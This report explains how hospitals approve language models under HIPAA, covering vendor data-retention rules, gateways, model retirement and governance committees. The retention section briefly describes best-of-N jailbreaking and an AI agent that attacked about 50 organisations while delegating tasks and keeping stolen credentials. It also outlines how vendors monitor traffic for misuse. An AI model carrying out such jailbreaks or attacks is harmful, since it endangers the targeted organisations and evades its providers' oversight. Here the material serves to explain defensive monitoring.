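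A hospital should therefore read the auditor's report rather than rely on the badge. It should check whether the report covers the product and access route the hospital uses, which period the auditor tested, and which controls failed. The report will not cover any safety system the company has added since that period.

That last point matters for the newest arrangements, which depend on software that reads customers' text while keeping it from staff. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed how its software would do this. OpenAI's data-controls page now refers customers to a technical white paper. A hospital's security team can ask whether any outside auditor has tested the design the paper describes.

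## Which model versions the agreements cover

Even after a hospital has signed a BAA and chosen its retention setting, the agreement may not cover the model version it wants to use. The vendor may attach a stricter retention rule to that version, offer it or one of its features only as a preview, sell it through a platform the BAA does not cover, run it in only some regions, or retire it. In 2026, one such retention rule led to a public disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI.

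### Anthropic's Covered Models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts to its most capable models, and their replies, for at least 30 days. It calls these models Covered Models. They are models whose abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, go well beyond earlier generations and make misuse more dangerous. The rule applies on every platform that offers the model, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six so far:

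| Date of designation | Generally available | Approved partners only |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 31 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and so are Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic adds safeguards to the Fable versions, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. Most hospitals will only ever have access to Fable. All other Claude models keep their existing terms.

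Anthropic's reason for retaining data is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Any one version might look like an odd question, but the whole series is hard to mistake for anything but an attack. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent targeting about 50 organisations handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

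Anthropic also wants to catch thieves who use a business customer's stolen credentials. This reason applies to hospitals, because requests made with a stolen API key look like the hospital's own until somebody compares them with the traffic the hospital normally sends.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

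### "Zero retention only" and "BAA required"

Suppose two hospitals use Claude to draft letters, and both have a BAA with Anthropic. Hospital A allows only vendors that store nothing, so it uses the ordinary API with zero data retention. Hospital B requires a BAA but accepts some storage, so it uses the HIPAA-ready API. In November 2026 both try to move to Claude Fable 5.2.

Hospital B's requests succeed. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, the BAA covers Covered Models on the HIPAA-ready API, which runs with standard retention. Hospital A's requests fail unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception. The error message for Fable 5 includes the text "your organization or workspace must have data retention enabled".

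An engineer at hospital A could easily cause a breach by following that message. An administrator can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace (a subdivision of the account) and keep zero retention everywhere else. Requests to Fable 5.2 from that workspace then work. But Anthropic's BAA covers the ordinary API only when zero data retention is on, so that workspace is not covered and nobody may send PHI through it. Hospital A would need a separate HIPAA-ready organisation, because Anthropic does not allow both arrangements in one API account.

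| Route to Claude | Retention | Anthropic's BAA applies | Covered Models available |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready API | Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary API | Zero | Yes | Only if Anthropic authorises it |
| Ordinary API | Standard | No | Yes |
| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Claude Enterprise plan | Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code on Claude Enterprise, with the HIPAA configuration | Standard | Yes | Yes |
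| Claude Code on Claude Enterprise | Zero | Yes | Only if Anthropic authorises it |
| Claude Code on Claude Enterprise, without the HIPAA configuration | Standard | No | Yes |

In three rows, Covered Models are available with a BAA without special permission, and in all three Anthropic keeps the text for 30 days. Hospital B therefore has to add that copy to its risk analysis. Hospital A's rule is stricter than HIPAA, which sets no retention limit, and it puts the hospital at a disadvantage only if Fable 5.2 does the job better than the older Claude models it can still use.

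### OpenAI's answer

On 19 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models, though it agreed with Anthropic about the danger. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each question looks harmless, but together they may be the start of an attack.

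OpenAI disagreed about who should hold the text. Under its Private Safety Processing, the customer stores the text and OpenAI receives only alerts. OpenAI said it was also developing a version in which it would store the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. A customer who appeals an alert can choose to share the conversation.

In a risk report published a week earlier, Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. It kept the rule because it considered stored data essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

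OpenAI began releasing Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. By November, OpenAI's data-controls page listed it as a form of zero data retention, with technical requirements customers must meet.

The same page weakens the August promise. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for specific customers, after telling them in writing. It may then move those customers' use of the models to private retention or, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, to safety retention, which lets its staff read flagged text. The BAA still covers PHI in both cases, so OpenAI could end zero retention for hospital A on one model without breaching its contract. OpenAI makes exceptions for specific customers, whereas Anthropic sets its rule for specific models and then exempts some customers.

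### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's position two weeks later. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, the company described a system it had designed with more than 100 customers, including health care organisations and the largest US banks. The system has three parts, and customers can turn each on separately:

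- The customer stores the text for monitoring in its own cloud account.
- The customer encrypts the text with its own keys.
- Software does all the reviewing, so no Anthropic employee reads flagged text.

The software checks a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials, and alerts the customer.

Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and replies on their own servers, using a system in public beta. Each alert arrives as a "Safety Case", a file without prompts or replies, so hospital staff have to look up the conversation in their own storage. Pogorelec reports that the beta works on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's Foundry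 to follow. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the checks and the text never leaves the provider's environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay for the storage.

Until the system is ready for everyone, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention, though it may change or withdraw the offer. The offer covers a customer's "own internal business applications", which seems to include a letter-drafting tool that a hospital built for its own staff. A start-up that sells such a tool to hospitals would need separate terms with Anthropic to pass the option on, so a hospital buying the tool should ask to see those terms.

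It is less clear whether a hospital can use the new system with patient data. Anthropic's BAA generally excludes beta features unless Anthropic lists them as eligible. Anthropic now describes three arrangements for its API ("legacy" zero data retention, HIPAA readiness and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards), which suggests that a customer picks one. A hospital should get written confirmation that its BAA covers the beta before sending notes through it.

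### The case for and against the 30-day copy

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that software needs a record of several weeks to spot a pattern across them. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the consultancy Greyhound Research makes the same point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He says Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert.

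The vendor has good safety reasons to hold the text. Its investigators can compare accounts and may recognise an attack spread across several customers, each of which sees only part of it. If customers store the text themselves, an attacker who is a customer will hold the evidence. Both companies offer customer storage only to customers they have judged eligible, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

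It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the stored copy improves safety, because Anthropic's announcement gives no count of attacks that it found in stored text after its checks on single requests had missed them. Monitoring a hospital's letter-drafting tool probably adds little safety, except when somebody steals the tool's key.

For patients, the drawback is one more stored copy of their notes, which is kept for more than 30 days if Anthropic's systems flag it. How much risk this adds depends on what else the hospital stores. Duke already logs every prompt and reply in its record-search tool, so a vendor's copy would give attackers a second target. At a hospital that logs nothing, the vendor's copy might be the only stored record of the exchange.

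Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR forbids a vendor to store notes for 30 days under a proper contract. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the legal barrier when it reports that health care providers and other regulated firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. A European hospital does have to show that the storage is necessary, and it is unsettled whether a vendor that monitors for its own purposes becomes a controller. Many hospitals have also promised "no retention" in their policies, consent forms or partner contracts, and those promises bind them even where the law allows storage.

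Moving the copy to the hospital solves one privacy problem, because flagged notes are then checked by the hospital's own staff, who already work under its confidentiality rules. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A university hospital with a security team can do that, but a clinic with six doctors probably can't and may be better off with a vendor that stores the text under a BAA.

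Gogia considers the technology entirely workable. His remaining concern is that customers have few ways to confirm what the software does with text it must decrypt to read.

### Previews and betas

Vendors often exclude unfinished features from the BAA, and an excluded feature may have nearly the same name in code as a covered one. OpenAI's BAA can cover its `web_search` tool if the programmer turns off live internet access. The `web_search_preview` tool ignores that setting and behaves as if live access were on. A hospital that approved offline search but whose code uses `web_search_preview` would be sending queries to the live web outside its BAA.

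Anthropic says its BAA excludes beta products such as Claude in Office, Claude Slides and Claude Docs. A doctor may therefore paste a discharge letter into the hospital's approved Claude chat but may not open it with Anthropic's Office tool, even though both may run the same model. Staff can't be expected to know this, so the hospital has to switch off the excluded products or name them to staff.

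### The same version on another platform

Claude Fable 5.2 is available through Anthropic's apps and API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry, and the steps for moving to it differ by platform. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, customers have to enable data retention before they can use the model. Foundry applies one retention setting to a whole Azure subscription, so a hospital with zero retention there needs a second subscription to use the model. Hospitals can access Fable 5.2 through Claude Platform on AWS but still cannot use it for PHI.

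Anthropic's pages conflict on whether its BAA covers Claude in Foundry. The page on Covered Models and the BAA excludes services bought through an outside cloud provider. The API retention page includes Claude in Foundry if the customer has a BAA with Anthropic and the HIPAA configuration on its Azure subscription. The retention page is more specific, so it is probably the better guide, but a hospital should ask Anthropic to confirm coverage in writing and keep the answer.

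### Where the version runs

Where a vendor agrees to store or process data can also depend on the model version. OpenAI offers GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra with data residency only in the United States and the European Union, so a British hospital that keeps its data in OpenAI's British region cannot move to either model without giving up that region. In the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI lists only three models for local processing: GPT-5.6 Luna, one snapshot of GPT-5.5 and one of GPT-5.2.

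OpenAI offers GPT-6 Sol with European data residency in its standard mode but not in its fast mode. The law limits the countries where a German hospital can have patient data processed, so the hospital would have to rule out the fast mode even if it had approved the model.

To use a region outside the United States, a customer must also get OpenAI's approval for one of its special retention settings and sign a contract amendment on retention. If a project is set to "global", the programmer picks the region for each request by sending it to a regional address. A request sent to the ordinary address may run anywhere, so a hospital that needs European processing should create a European project or have its gateway refuse the ordinary address.

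### When the vendor retires a version

Vendors offer each fixed model version only for a limited time. They first deprecate it, which means they announce an end date, and then retire it. Requests to a retired version fail.

In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In August 2025, for example, it announced that it would retire both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October. Microsoft also gave 60 days' notice for generally available OpenAI models on Azure, and 30 days for previews. Vendors can change these periods, so when a hospital approves a version, it should record the current notice period and any retirement date already set.

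Sixty days is a short time for a hospital to switch to a replacement version. Duke's security review of its search tool ran from January to April 2026. Checking a replacement should take less time than a first review, but the hospital still has to run its test cases on the new version, have clinicians read the results, adjust its instructions to the model and get approval. If it misses the date, its clinicians lose the tool or start using a version the hospital hasn't tested. Once the old version is retired, the hospital can't go back to it if the new one turns out worse.

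The replacement may also come with different terms. Suppose hospital A uses an older Claude model with zero retention. When Anthropic retires that model, the obvious successor may be a Covered Model, and hospital A would have to choose between its zero-retention rule and the upgrade. It would be sensible to check the successor's retention, platform and region as soon as the deprecation notice arrives, before starting weeks of clinical tests.

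If a research team is extracting diagnoses from 5,000 notes and the model version retires after 3,000, another version will have to process the rest. A difference between the early and late patients could then come from the change of model. The team can rerun all the notes on the new version, or run a few hundred on both versions before the old one retires and report how often they disagree. Nobody will be able to repeat the original analysis exactly after that, so the team should save the outputs as well as the code.

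Vendors also retire features. OpenAI shut down its Videos API on 24 September 2026 and does not promise that customers can still download their files afterwards. Before a feature shuts down, a hospital should copy any data stored there that it must keep.

Some interruptions come without a deprecation notice. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that the two models had returned after US export controls prompted by a jailbreak technique. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic had designated the model only three weeks earlier. A hospital that had built its letters around Fable 5 in June would have needed a second approved version at once, and a quick retest when the model came back, because a new classifier can block clinical text that the old one let through.

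Vendors retire models partly because old ones take up computers that newer ones could use and may lack newer safeguards. A hospital that needs a version to stay available for years can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where no vendor can withdraw it. The hospital then has to maintain the machines, and the model is usually less capable than the best commercial ones.

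## How health systems approve models

Doctors don't have time to look up which Claude models keep prompts for 30 days or which OpenAI endpoints the hospital's BAA covers. Health systems therefore tend to choose models centrally and use software to limit staff to the ones reviewers have accepted. Nearly all published accounts come from university hospitals and cancer centres with their own engineers. Community hospitals more often buy AI as a feature of other software and publish little about how they choose it, so this section probably reflects practice at better-resourced institutions.

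### One request through a gateway

Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system, sends its language-model requests through its own gateway. Its engineers explain the design in Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), an article from the university's AI institute. The gateway gives the hospital one place to authorise, log and monitor requests, whichever company supplies the model. Gateways differ in detail, but a request for a chart summary typically goes through these steps:

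1. The doctor opens the assistant from a patient's chart, and the hospital's login system confirms who is asking.
2. The gateway compares the model named in the request with the list approved for that application and refuses any other.
3. The gateway attaches the hospital's own key for the contracted service and forwards the request there. Staff never see the key, so they can't use it from another program.
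4. The gateway records the time, user, application, model and number of tokens. Some hospitals also store the full text.
5. The gateway counts the request against a usage limit, and slows or refuses requests that exceed it.
6. If something goes wrong, an administrator removes the model from the list, which stops every application that uses it.

The sign-in step must also determine which patients the doctor may ask about. At Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, the Epic record system issues a digital token when a doctor starts the assistant. The token limits the assistant to the selected patient and to data the doctor could already open (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*). Duke's security reviewers found that an early version of Scout, which ran outside Epic, relied on Epic to decide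 which patients a user could see and made no check of its own. Yeh and colleagues report that the developers fixed this weakness before the wider release, and that testers who deliberately tried to extract other patients' data failed.

Stanford's software automatically picks a model, partly by the length of the request, so the doctor doesn't know in advance which one it will use. Reviewers there have to accept every model the software might choose for a task.

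Saint-Luc uses LiteLLM, a gateway program, to enforce usage limits and spread requests across several copies of its model. Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, where the *EHR-MCP* team works, uses the same program to route requests to GPT-4.1 on Azure.

A gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it, so it can't stop a doctor from pasting a note into a chatbot on a personal phone or a research team from using its own cloud account. It also keeps the hospital's keys and logs in one place, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. If it fails, every AI tool that relies on it can stop working at once.

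### Stanford's two gateways and UCSF's Versa

Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tested 12 models on clinic notes from 100 patients with lung disease. Their paper, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, documents unusually well how they accessed the models. They ran the commercial models in February and March 2025 and the open-weight models after those were released that August.

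| Route | Models | Where the models ran |
|---|---|---|
| API Management gateway | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Azure for OpenAI's models, Amazon Bedrock for Claude |
| AI Hub gateway | o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Azure for OpenAI's models, Amazon Bedrock for Claude |
| Direct connection to Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro, experimental build | Google's Vertex AI |
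| Stanford's own machine | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | Inside Stanford |

The team removed names, birth dates and record numbers with a simple pattern-matching program, but did not fully de-identify the notes and relied on BAAs with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements are puzzling, because the gateways sent the notes to Microsoft and Amazon, whose own BAAs would normally govern those routes. Stanford may well have had BAAs with Microsoft and Amazon, but a reviewer relying on the paper's list would check the wrong contracts. The Gemini route used an experimental build, the only version of Gemini 2.0 Pro that Google offered there at the time. Vendors often exclude unfinished products from their BAAs, so Google's may not have covered it.

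Through the gateways, the researchers could record dated snapshots for Claude but only an alias such as `gpt-4o` for OpenAI's models, because the institution managed the underlying snapshot and the reply did not identify it. Later readers therefore cannot tell which snapshot of an OpenAI model was used. A gateway's administrators can solve this by keeping a dated record of the snapshot behind each alias.

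The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has a comparable platform called Versa. Far, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model chatbot-based text-to-SQL application*, used it to access GPT-4o on Azure. They write that the cloud company supplies HIPAA-eligible hosting, while UCSF controls access, logs, network isolation and the use of PHI. Copying their software without similar controls would not make another hospital compliant.

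UCSF is more cautious with agents, programs in which a model chooses its own queries. *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* (Bellucci, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to query a database of more than six million patients. UCSF had de-identified the data by HIPAA's safe harbor method, and the models received only query results, never free-text notes, although Versa's BAA would have allowed them to receive more. The researchers also blocked changes to the database in the model's instructions, in the software that checks each query and in the database account's permissions.

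Bellucci and colleagues write that prompts stay on UCSF's network because they go to an Amazon endpoint on its premises. But an endpoint only receives requests, and Amazon ordinarily runs Bedrock's models on its own machines, so the prompts may still leave the network. As at Groningen, a reviewer should ask where the model runs.

### Users, costs and problems in larger rollouts

Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston was among the first hospitals to offer a language model to its whole workforce. Renato Umeton and colleagues described the project in *GPT-4 in a Cancer Center* (NEJM AI, March 2024). Staff may use the system, GPT4DFCI, for operations, administration and research, but not in direct clinical care. It runs inside a private network, and Dana-Farber introduced it to staff in phases over about a year, according to CDO Magazine's *Private and Secure GenAI Tool Supports Operations and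 Research at Dana-Farber* (2024). The institute trained a workforce of 12,500, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Dana-Farber Deploys GPT-4 AI for Research*.

Dana-Farber's rule limits what the model may be used for, which keeps the model's mistakes away from treatment decisions, but it is hard to enforce in borderline cases. A doctor who asks the tool to summarise a drug trial for a grant application may remember the answer when treating a patient the next day.

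Stanford expanded access in stages. In January 2024 it launched SecureGPT, a web page where staff can use patient records with language models. SecureGPT now offers 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Staff had to copy text out of the chart, which limited how much they used it, so Stanford built ChatEHR, which loads the patient's record into the model directly. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that a test began with 15 users in January 2025 and grew to 150. In September 2025, after executives reviewed the results, Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners.

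In ChatEHR's first three months, 1,075 people used it in 23,000 sessions, and the models cost about $1,500 a month, or $0.16 a query. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to *ChatEHR*, a page from the research group of Nigam Shah, who helped lead the project.

Stanford estimates that the chat tool saves $2.2 million a year in staff time. The estimate assumes that 100 people a day make three queries each, every day of the year, and that each query saves ten minutes, a figure nobody measured. Duke has stronger evidence of time saved, from a randomised trial in which clinicians finished chart tasks 37.6% faster with Scout.

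Shah and colleagues used software to split 719 of ChatEHR's summaries into separate claims and check each against the patient's record. The summaries contained an average of 2.33 claims that the record did not support, of which 1.60 contradicted it and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half of the summaries had one such claim or none. Common mistakes in an earlier sample included putting events in the wrong order and confusing laboratory values.

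On 9 July 2026 Duke gave 8,306 staff accounts access to Scout, on condition that users first took an online course of about 11 minutes. Within 29 days, 1,768 people had started using it. The models cost an estimated $11,926 in the week of 27 July, or about $620,000 a year at that rate. But the average cost of a task fell from $1.12 in early August to $0.25 in the 30 days to 23 September.

Searching a patient's whole history typically cost Duke $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days, so the team removed the one-click option for the whole history. Users can still enter the dates by hand. The change also helped privacy because most requests now send less of the chart to the model, in line with HIPAA's minimum necessary rule.

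In May 2026, Scout's developers also found that one of its search components could fail partway through a task, leaving the model to answer without any evidence from the chart. They moved the check for evidence to just before the answer, and they now run two automatic tests for this fault before every release.

Some health systems build their own tools to avoid vendors' prices. *Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial AI scribes cost $99 to $600 per physician per month, or about $1.2 million to $7.2 million a year for 1,000 physicians. Alberta Health Services, the Canadian province's public health authority, developed its own scribe with university researchers and runs it on a data platform it already used. The team has released the code, so other hospitals can run the scribe in their own systems and keep the recordings and notes there.

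### Running the model inside the hospital

Saint-Luc runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own server rather than sending patient data to an outside model. The hospital connects the model to Epic. In a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians, 18 used it daily and five stopped using it. The hospital then opened it to doctors, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it, and just over half of them used it at least once a week.

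The hospital gained control over its data, its retention periods and the timing of model changes. It could state in its data protection impact assessment that no patient data leaves its infrastructure. But it also took on duties that a vendor would otherwise have. It notified the Belgian medicines agency that the assistant was a medical device made in-house, under a provision of EU law that requires the hospital to meet safety and quality management standards.

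The server cost $400,000, which Griot and colleagues concede most hospitals can't afford. If it lasts five years and use stays at the 2025 level, the hardware alone will cost about $2.30 per conversation, compared with Stanford's $0.16 per query. The comparison is unfair to Saint-Luc, because the server also does clinical coding and research and could handle far more conversations. Griot and colleagues think a hospital could run a smaller model for many of the same tasks on equipment costing less than $50,000.

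The quality of the answers is less clear. Doctors in the pilot rated only 47 of 815 eligible replies, 25 of them favourably, and the study did not measure time saved or effects on patients.

University Hospital Bonn, in Germany, runs its language model on a network with no route to the internet. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a local model can leak data, for example through a flaw in the open-source software around it. The network can connect only to services such as the hospital's own login server, at fixed addresses. Software keeps testing the barrier and shuts the system down if it finds a way out. The hospital's data protection and information security officers approved this design for notes with patients' names still in them.

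In a one-week pilot in July 2025, 22 radiologists used DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model, with ten ready-made instructions. None reported a dangerous error in six of the tasks, including translating reports and simplifying them for patients. Three of the 16 who used it to write a report's conclusion from the findings reported at least one. The radiologists rated the system's stability at 10 out of 10 and its speed at 7, but it never received more than two requests at once. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of how the service performs under load, and the hospital now offers it to its more than 10,000 employees.

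Hospitals may also lose less quality than they fear by using local models, at least on narrow tasks. In the Stanford lung study, the two gpt-oss models and the best commercial models answered yes-or-no questions about a note as accurately as specialist physicians, though the gpt-oss models had the advantage of being some months newer. The gpt-oss models did worse at choosing among several diagnoses, with 91.1% and 88.0% accuracy.

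### Who decides, and what they ask

A hospital needs several kinds of reviewer because people who can judge a contract can rarely judge a drug dose.

| Reviewers | What they need to know | A published example |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy or data protection officer | Whether the disclosure is lawful and who keeps copies | Bonn's officer limited chat storage to 30 days |
| Information security | Whether data can leave the hospital or reach the wrong user | Bonn's officer required a live audit and a document on the software's design |
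| Legal and compliance | Which contracts and laws apply, and what they demand of the hospital | Bonn's department required a course on AI before staff could log in, because of the EU's AI Act |
| Clinicians | Whether the output is accurate enough for the task | Saint-Luc's specialist "champions" try a new model before other staff receive it |
| Staff representatives | Whether managers will use the logs to watch employees | Bonn's works council ruled out usage statistics for monitoring staff |
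| Senior management | Who pays for the tool and answers for it | Stanford's executives reviewed the pilot before the wider release |

These reviewers' requirements can conflict. Duke stores every prompt and reply so that it can trace which users a fault affected. Bonn deletes chats within 30 days and promised its works council not to monitor individuals, so it could not trace a two-month-old fault this way. A German hospital that copied Duke's logging would probably have to renegotiate it with its staff.

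Reviews can also take months. Duke's security office began reviewing Scout in January 2026 and approved it on 3 April, and the compliance office and a committee for clinical algorithms had approved it by 27 April. During the reviews, Duke kept adding users under a research protocol, with each user's written consent. This let the team find faults early, but it depended on a research board that already oversaw the project, which many hospitals lack.

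Some centres send all their algorithms to one committee. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence governance in oncology* describes the first year of such a committee at an American cancer centre. The committee registered and monitored 26 AI models and two pilots of AI scribes, and reviewed 33 nomograms, which are charts or formulas for estimating a patient's risk. The centre uses an information sheet for each model, a risk-assessment form and a tool for tracking models until they are retired.

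Outside guidance gives these committees little help in deciding whether to approve a particular model. *Making shiny objects illuminating* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) notes that advice from groups such as the Coalition for Health AI is not binding and may be too idealistic to follow. In September 2025 the coalition published guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. The guidance recommends, among other things, that hospitals set up governance, protect data, monitor quality and train staff, but it is voluntary and leaves the choice of model to each hospital.

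### What approved lists permit

Many institutions publish a list of approved tools. Under Columbia University's *Attestations for the Use of Generative AI Tools* (2024), medical staff may put PHI only into tools on the university's list, which includes its enterprise version of ChatGPT. They sign a statement accepting these rules.

Mount Sinai's medical school in New York also provides ChatGPT and has a BAA with OpenAI, which it reports passed the school's cybersecurity assessment. Yet users must agree not to send PHI to the service or connect it to outside apps such as Google Drive. The school does not explain why it prohibits PHI despite having a BAA. One plausible reason is that the service, ChatGPT Edu, is mainly for students and a select group of staff, and the BAA is a precaution so that OpenAI has a contractual duty to protect a patient's note if someone pastes one in against the rules.

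A clinician who moved from Columbia to Mount Sinai could therefore break the rules by using a product of the same name in a way that was permitted the month before. Staff need their own institution's list, even if they know that OpenAI has signed a BAA.

The lists have weaknesses. Columbia's statement names a product, ChatGPT, whose models change while its name stays the same. It also tells staff that no data will leave the "walled garden" of Columbia's secure instance, although OpenAI runs that instance. Lists go out of date as institutions change suppliers. 24x7, a trade magazine, reports that Stanford Medicine Children's Health, which ran its own chatbot for more than a year, is beginning to adopt OpenAI's product for health care.

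### Why one approval names a version, a configuration and a use

Far and colleagues' project at UCSF shows why approving a platform isn't enough. The platform, Versa, met the rules for PHI, but the better version of their chatbot, which turned doctors' questions into database queries, fully answered only 19 of 30 questions. A clinical reviewer could reasonably reject that system even if a privacy officer reasonably approved it.

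The use matters even when the model and the server stay the same. Bonn's radiologists found that a model did well at translation but not at conclusions. The configuration matters because it determines where copies of the data remain and includes the instructions that make a task safe. After Scout added up drug doses wrongly, Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate a dose. Any approval of that task now depends on the instruction and on this version of the model following it, which another version might do less often.

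Such narrow approvals create a lot of work. Stanford has 18 models and seven automations, which are fixed tasks that run on many charts. Reviewing every pair would take 126 reviews, not counting those needed when someone changes an instruction. Hospitals can reduce this work by reviewing the platform once and then asking for more evidence as a task is used more widely.

Duke's requirements for SmartTasks, which are prompts that users save for reuse, increase with the number of people who will use them. A user may write one freely but must check each result. To share it with up to about five people, the user's team must test it on at least five patients and reach a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance. For 6 to 20 people, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs, including for safety. Use across the health system requires approval by a central committee and continuing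 automatic checks. By August 2026, staff had run 752 SmartTasks, and two had passed the last of these stages.

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated these thresholds, and the first is weak. With five patients, a success rate above 85% means getting all five right, and a prompt that fails for one patient in ten would still pass 59% of the time. The rule is acceptable only because the stage is so small and users are supposed to check the output.

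### A worked decision

Suppose a hospital in Ohio wants a model to draft discharge summaries on its adult medical wards. Many of its charts contain letters from a partner clinic, and the hospital's contract with the clinic promises that no outside company will store them. The hospital is invented, but the vendors' terms are those of the last two sections. It has four candidates:

- Claude Fable 5.2, a new model, on Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API, with 30-day retention under a BAA.
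- An older Claude model on Anthropic's ordinary API, with zero data retention under a BAA.
- A GPT model on Azure, under Microsoft's BAA, with modified monitoring.
- An open-weight model on the hospital's own server.

| Test | New Claude model | Older Claude model | GPT on Azure | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA permits the purpose (treatment) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A BAA covers this route | Yes | Yes, while zero retention is on | Yes | Not needed, unless a contractor can see PHI |
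| No outside company stores the notes | No, Anthropic keeps them for 30 days | No, Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years | Yes, if the tool avoids features that store data | Yes |
| Who decides when the version ends | Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft | The hospital |

HIPAA rules out none of the four models. The partner clinic's contract rules out the new Claude model and, read strictly, the older one too, because "zero" retention has an exception for flagged text. The hospital could ask the clinic to accept that exception, which would make the older model eligible. If the clinic also accepted 30 days of storage, the new model would be eligible too. It makes sense to settle this before testing, since a phone call to the clinic could save doctors weeks of work.

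Suppose doctors review 100 drafts from each of the two remaining models and find dangerous errors in three from the Azure model and seven from the local model. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The hospital has nobody to repair a server at weekends, so it chooses Azure. A hospital that already ran such a server might reasonably choose the local model.

The permitted models would change with the purpose or the country. A research team whose waiver did not allow sharing with outside companies could run the same notes only through the local model until the review board amended the waiver. In Germany, each cloud route would need a C5 report covering the exact service, an approved processing location, an establishment in Germany and a secrecy undertaking from the provider. A route that lacked any of these would be ruled out, whatever its clinical results.

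The Ohio hospital's approval should name the dated snapshot, the Azure subscription and region, the monitoring setting, the instructions, the kinds of notes sent and the wards involved. It should state that a doctor edits every draft, and record the snapshot's retirement date, the person responsible and what the wards will do if the tool stops. If the platform can upgrade models automatically, the hospital should turn that off.

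### When the hospital has to decide again

Each item in the approval can change, and the change determines which part of the review to repeat.

| Change | What to review again |
|---|---|
| Microsoft retires the snapshot, or the hospital wants a newer one | Retention, region and contract terms for the new version, then clinical tests |
| Microsoft changes its monitoring or storage terms | The risk analysis and the promise to the partner clinic |
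| A developer adds batch jobs or saved conversations | Where the feature stores text and for how long |
| The team rewrites the instructions or adds laboratory results | Clinical tests, and whether the task needs the extra data |
| A children's ward asks for the tool | Clinical tests on children's notes |
| Researchers want to study the notes with it | The legal basis, and the research board's approval |
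| A draft harms a patient, or notes go astray | The whole approval, with the tool switched off if necessary |

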